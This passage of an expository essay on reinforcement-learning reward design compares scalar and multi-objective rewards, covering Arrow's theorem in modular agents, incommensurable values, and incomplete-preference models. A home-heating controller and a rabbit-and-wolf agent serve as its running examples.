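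They also note two familiar drawbacks of linear sums, that the best compromise may be unsupported and that good weights are hard to find. In their research on preventing side effects, tuning single-reward agents took much more time and effort than tuning multi-objective agents on some problems.

A nonlinear formula can select unsupported policies, but computing it outside the agent can make learning harder. Suppose the goal is to save energy while keeping a comfort score above a threshold. The score may be above the threshold at noon and below it by evening, so nobody can calculate the correct reward until the day ends. The agent receives zero for 23 hours and a single reward at midnight, and has to work out which of its 24 decisions mattered. An agent that receives separate values for energy and comfort each hour can learn how its actions affect each one, and apply the threshold itself.

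Another argument against a single scale is that preferences change. An agent trained only on the summed reward has to learn again when the weights change. Vamplew and colleagues mention how quickly public attitudes have shifted on climate change, animal rights and public health. An agent that has learned about each objective separately could in principle adapt at once, but in practice, as with weight-conditioned policies, it adapts well only to preferences it has trained on.

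Both sides say their approach is more general. *Reward is Enough* argues that a solution to the general problem of maximizing reward also covers special cases such as multi-objective learning. Vamplew and colleagues answer that a single reward is the special case, because it is a vector with one component. They are right mathematically, but this doesn't show that any particular task needs more than one component.

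Animals have separate signals for hunger, thirst and pain, and food becomes more valuable to an animal when it is hungry. This is evidence against a fixed exchange rate between food and water, but weaker evidence against a single scale, because a designer can include hunger in the state and let the reward for food depend on it.

Vamplew and colleagues accept that their preferred agent also turns vectors into single numbers, but it does so internally, after receiving the separate rewards, using a utility function that people can replace. They also accept that this takes more computation, especially with many objectives, and that the algorithms are less mature. Their disagreement with Sutton is therefore mostly about when to combine the objectives and which formula to use.

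### Three situations in which to wait

Roijers and colleagues identify three situations that call for multi-objective methods and illustrate them with a public transport system that should keep both journey times and pollution low.

In the first situation, the weights are unknown when the agent learns but known when it acts. Economists can estimate what an hour of commuting costs in lost productivity, but the operator has to buy pollution credits at a market price that changes constantly, so it can't scalarize the objectives in advance. Scalarizing is trivial once the day's price is known, but planning the whole system again every day may take too long. The operator can instead compute a set of policies in advance that contains the best one for every possible price, then look up the right one each morning.

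In the second case, nobody can state the weights at any point. A new train line might make the system more efficient but spoil a beautiful view. An economist could in principle estimate the value of the lost view from the fall in nearby house prices. Roijers and colleagues object that this forces people to weigh hypothetical trade-offs, which is often much harder than choosing between actual alternatives. The difficulty grows when a committee or legislature decides, because its members want different things. Software can remove the policies that would not be best under any weights and let people choose from the rest.

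In the third situation, the weights and the formula are known, but the formula is nonlinear. Converting the problem into one with a single additive reward may require so many extra states that the new problem can't be solved. A specialized method can be the better choice even though scalarizing is possible.

None of these situations requires values that can't be compared. Roijers and colleagues assume that somebody always reduces the vector to a single utility before a policy runs, even if only implicitly. They call this the utility-based approach and contrast it with work that assumes the Pareto front is the right answer. A Pareto front may contain many policies that no user would want.

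### Arrow's theorem inside an agent

The problem is more fundamental when objectives have no common scale and nobody supplies one. In modular reinforcement learning, an agent consists of several modules that each learn a different goal. A simulated rabbit, for example, might have one module for finding food and another for avoiding a wolf. At each step, every module calculates how good each action is for its own goal, and the agent usually adds these values and takes the action with the highest total. If different programmers wrote the modules, the values may not be comparable.

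In 2006, Sooraj Bhat, Charles Isbell and Michael Mateas treated such an agent as a small society and applied Arrow's theorem, a famous result about voting. Simpkins and Isbell (2019), in *Composable Modular Reinforcement Learning*, list five properties that a rule for combining the modules should have:

- Universality: it works for any set of modules.
- Unanimity: if every module prefers an action, the agent takes it.
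- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the ranking of two actions doesn't depend on what other actions are available.
- Scale invariance: rescaling one module's values doesn't change the choice.
- Non-dictatorship: no module always gets its way.

With three or more actions, no rule has all five properties. Majority voting, for example, can produce a cycle. Suppose a food module ranks north above east above south, a wolf module ranks east above south above north, and a shelter module ranks south above north above east. North beats east, east beats south, and south beats north, each by two votes to one, so every action loses to another.

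Several familiar methods escape the theorem by giving up a different property.

| Method | Property it gives up |
|---|---|
| Adding the values | Scale invariance |
| Min-max scaling, then adding | Independence of irrelevant alternatives |
| Strict priorities | Non-dictatorship |
| Majority votes between pairs | Universality, because some rankings produce a cycle |

This explains why adding the policy Wasteful could reverse the order of Low and High under min-max scaling. Any software that removes the effect of units without outside information must fail in some way. Multiplying the gains over a reference point preserves the ranking after a switch to Fahrenheit, but moving the reference point changes which heating policy wins. This method is therefore not an exception to the theorem, which in its usual form also allows each module's zero point to change.

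Bhat and colleagues' way out was a "benevolent dictator", a separate part of the agent that decides between the modules. Simpkins and Isbell built one, called Arbi-Q, which learns which module to obey in each state and has its own reward. In their rabbit world, that reward is 1 for finding food, 0 for meeting the wolf and 0.5 for any other step. When they multiplied the wolf module's rewards by ten, the scores of an agent that added the modules' values fell, while Arbi-Q's did not. (They scored both agents with Arbi-Q's own reward, which favours it in a direct comparison but doesn't explain why only the other agent got worse.)

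Arbi-Q doesn't depend on the modules' scales because a person has written a new, higher-level scale. That scale also sets an exchange rate between food and safety. Compared with an uneventful step, finding food gains 0.5 and meeting the wolf loses 0.5, so one meal makes up for being eaten once. This trade-off is more reasonable because the rabbit reappears after the wolf eats it.

### When no exchange rate is correct

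In the cases so far, a person who thought hard enough could always have supplied the missing scale. Some philosophers argue that no correct scale exists for certain values. They rely mainly on the small-improvement argument, which can be illustrated with the train line that spoils a view.

Suppose a councillor has studied the plans and thinks that building a railway line is neither better nor worse than keeping the view. The railway company then offers to cut every fare by one cent. This makes the line better than it was, but the councillor still doesn't think it is better than keeping the view. If the original line and the view had been equal in value, any improvement to the line would have made it better than the view. So the two were not equal, even though neither was better.

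In the 1980s, the legal philosopher Joseph Raz treated this pattern as the mark of incommensurability. On his view, reason can leave such a choice open, and a person who picks either option makes no mistake. Ruth Chang accepts that neither option is better and that they are not equal, but suggests that they can be "on a par", a fourth relation that still counts as a comparison. On either view, a single-number reward cannot represent the choice, because it can only make one option better than, worse than or equal to the other.

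One reply is that the line may be slightly better or slightly worse than the view, but the councillor doesn't know which because nobody can measure the difference accurately enough. A resident who can't say whether ten kelvin-hours are worth 4 or 5 kWh may be in the same position. Another reply is that "better" is vague, like "tall", so there is no sharp point at which cheaper tickets make the line better. The councillor's hesitation fits either explanation, so the argument is stronger evidence of gaps in people's stated preferences than of gaps in values.

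In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) apply this debate to reward design. They cite Chang's remark that a stick can't simply be greater than a billiard ball, only greater in some respect such as mass or length. The completeness axiom requires every pair of experiences to be comparable, even a walk on the beach and a breakfast, so a designer who writes a reward has ruled out incomparable values, perhaps without noticing. Abel and colleagues ask researchers to know what they give up by using rewards and to stay open to other ways of describing goals, but they don't propose abandoning rewards.

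*Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) argues that species in different ecological niches, such as grass and grasshoppers, can't be ranked against each other, and that organisms aim to persist and do well enough instead of maximizing anything. It concludes that no single reward can represent such a goal. The conclusion doesn't follow from the second point. A goal of doing well enough, such as keeping discomfort below 25 kelvin-hours, sorts all outcomes into acceptable and unacceptable ones, which is a complete ranking with many ties. The first point doesn't support the conclusion either, because no organism has to choose between being grass and being a grasshopper.

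### Preferences with gaps

If preferences have gaps, they can still be described mathematically. In 1962, the economist Robert Aumann developed a version of utility theory that does not assume completeness. He showed that, under suitable conditions, some utility function gives the higher number to the preferred option whenever a person strictly prefers one to the other. But the function also ranks the pairs that the person left unranked, so its values do not show where the gaps are.

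Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok found a way to keep them in 2004. They use a set of utility functions instead of one. Option A is at least as good as option B exactly when every function in the set agrees:

E[u(A)] ≥ E[u(B)] for every u in the set

The person prefers A to B only if every function in the set ranks A above B. If the functions rank the two differently, the person has no preference between them.

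Suppose a resident is sure that avoiding a kelvin-hour is worth between 0.3 and 0.6 kWh, but won't narrow the range further. The scalarized objective is linear in the exchange rate, so checking the two ends of the range is enough.

| Policy | Cost at 0.3 (kWh) | Cost at 0.6 (kWh) |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 14.0 | 26.0 |
| Medium | 17.5 | 25.0 |
| High | 20.6 | 21.2 |

No policy has a lower cost than another at both ends of the range, so the resident has no preference between any two of them. The model also reproduces the small-improvement argument. If Low used 1 kWh instead of 2, its costs would be 13 and 25. The improved Low would be better than the original at every rate, but still not better than High, which has a lower cost at 0.6.

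Pareto dominance is the extreme case of the same idea, in which the set contains every possible exchange rate. Narrowing the range makes it possible to rank some policies that Pareto dominance leaves unranked. If the resident could rule out rates above 0.45, Low would beat both other policies at every remaining rate, and the resident could choose it without specifying the rate more precisely.

Whether Medium is dominated depends on whether the controller may randomize. The earlier mixture of Low and High dominates Medium on average, so it is better at every rate in the range. If only the three fixed policies are available, neither Low nor High dominates Medium, even though Medium is not the best at any single rate.

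### An agent has to act

The main reply to these objections is that an agent can't avoid choosing. Even if the resident has no preference, doing nothing has a consequence, because the house gets cold. If the controller runs Low when it could have run High, it acts as if a kelvin-hour were worth at most 0.474 kWh. A defender of a single scale can argue that the exchange rate existed all along, and that leaving it unstated only makes it harder to check.

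The reply is strong against designers who think they can avoid trade-offs altogether, because a driving reward without an explicit weight for collisions still leads to some number of kilometres per collision. But it proves less than it seems to, since one choice between Low and High reveals only which side of 0.474 the rate falls on. And if a resident chooses Medium over both of the others, no constant rate fits, because Medium is unsupported. A curved formula can explain that choice, so the resident may still have a single, nonlinear scale.

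Another argument for a single scale is that gaps in the ranking lead to losses. Suppose the house runs Low, and the resident accepts a switch to High because neither is better. The resident then accepts a switch from High to a faulty version of Low that uses 4 kWh instead of 2 and is no warmer. This also seems acceptable, because neither High nor the faulty version is better at every rate between 0.3 and 0.6. After both switches, the house uses 2 kWh more than at the start for no benefit.

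A complete scale would prevent this, but so would a rule against switching to an option that is worse, at every rate in the range, than one already given up. The resident would then keep High or return to the original Low. Someone who follows this rule will often behave as if they had an exchange rate. For example, choosing High over both versions of Low fits any rate above 0.474. But that rate only describes the resident's choice and didn't guide it, and the same resident could choose Low next winter without making a mistake.

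How an agent should handle a range of rates depends on whether a correct rate exists. Suppose one does, and the resident considers every rate between 0.3 and 0.6 equally likely. Because costs are linear in the rate, the agent can minimize expected cost by replacing the range with its average, 0.45, and choosing the best policy at that rate, which is Low. If no rate is correct, there is no special reason to use the midpoint, and averaging invents a preference for the resident.

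A cautious designer might instead limit the worst-case loss from picking the wrong policy. Low's total is 4.8 kWh above the best policy's if the rate turns out to be 0.6, and High's is 6.6 kWh above it if the rate is 0.3. Medium's total is never more than 3.8 kWh above the best, so it has the smallest worst-case loss of the three fixed policies. This method also gives a complete ranking, but adding a new policy can change the losses and reverse the order of the old ones.

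### What the vector is for if someone must choose

Keeping a vector can change who chooses the final policy, when they choose it, and with what information, though someone still has to choose. An engineer who fixes a weight before training decides for residents they have never met. If the controller keeps energy and discomfort separate, residents can compare using 2 kWh with 40 kelvin-hours of discomfort to using 20 kWh with 2 kelvin-hours. Their choice may differ from the one implied by the weights they would have given in a questionnaire.

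A range of rates also lets the controller identify when to ask the resident. With a range of 0.3 to 0.6 kWh per kelvin-hour, it can heat without asking if 1 kWh would remove 5 kelvin-hours of discomfort, because that takes only 0.2 kWh per kelvin-hour. It can leave the heater off without asking if removing one kelvin-hour would take 3 kWh. It needs to ask only when the energy required per kelvin-hour falls within the range. A controller with a single rate of 0.45 would decide those cases too, without flagging them as doubtful.

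These advantages depend on someone being available to decide. There is no time to consult a car's passengers about a pedestrian, and votes among residents with different exchange rates may form a cycle (A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A), as the votes of the rabbit's modules did. In these cases the designer has to program a default in advance, and can check its exchange rates as with any other reward, by looking for outcomes that it scores equally.
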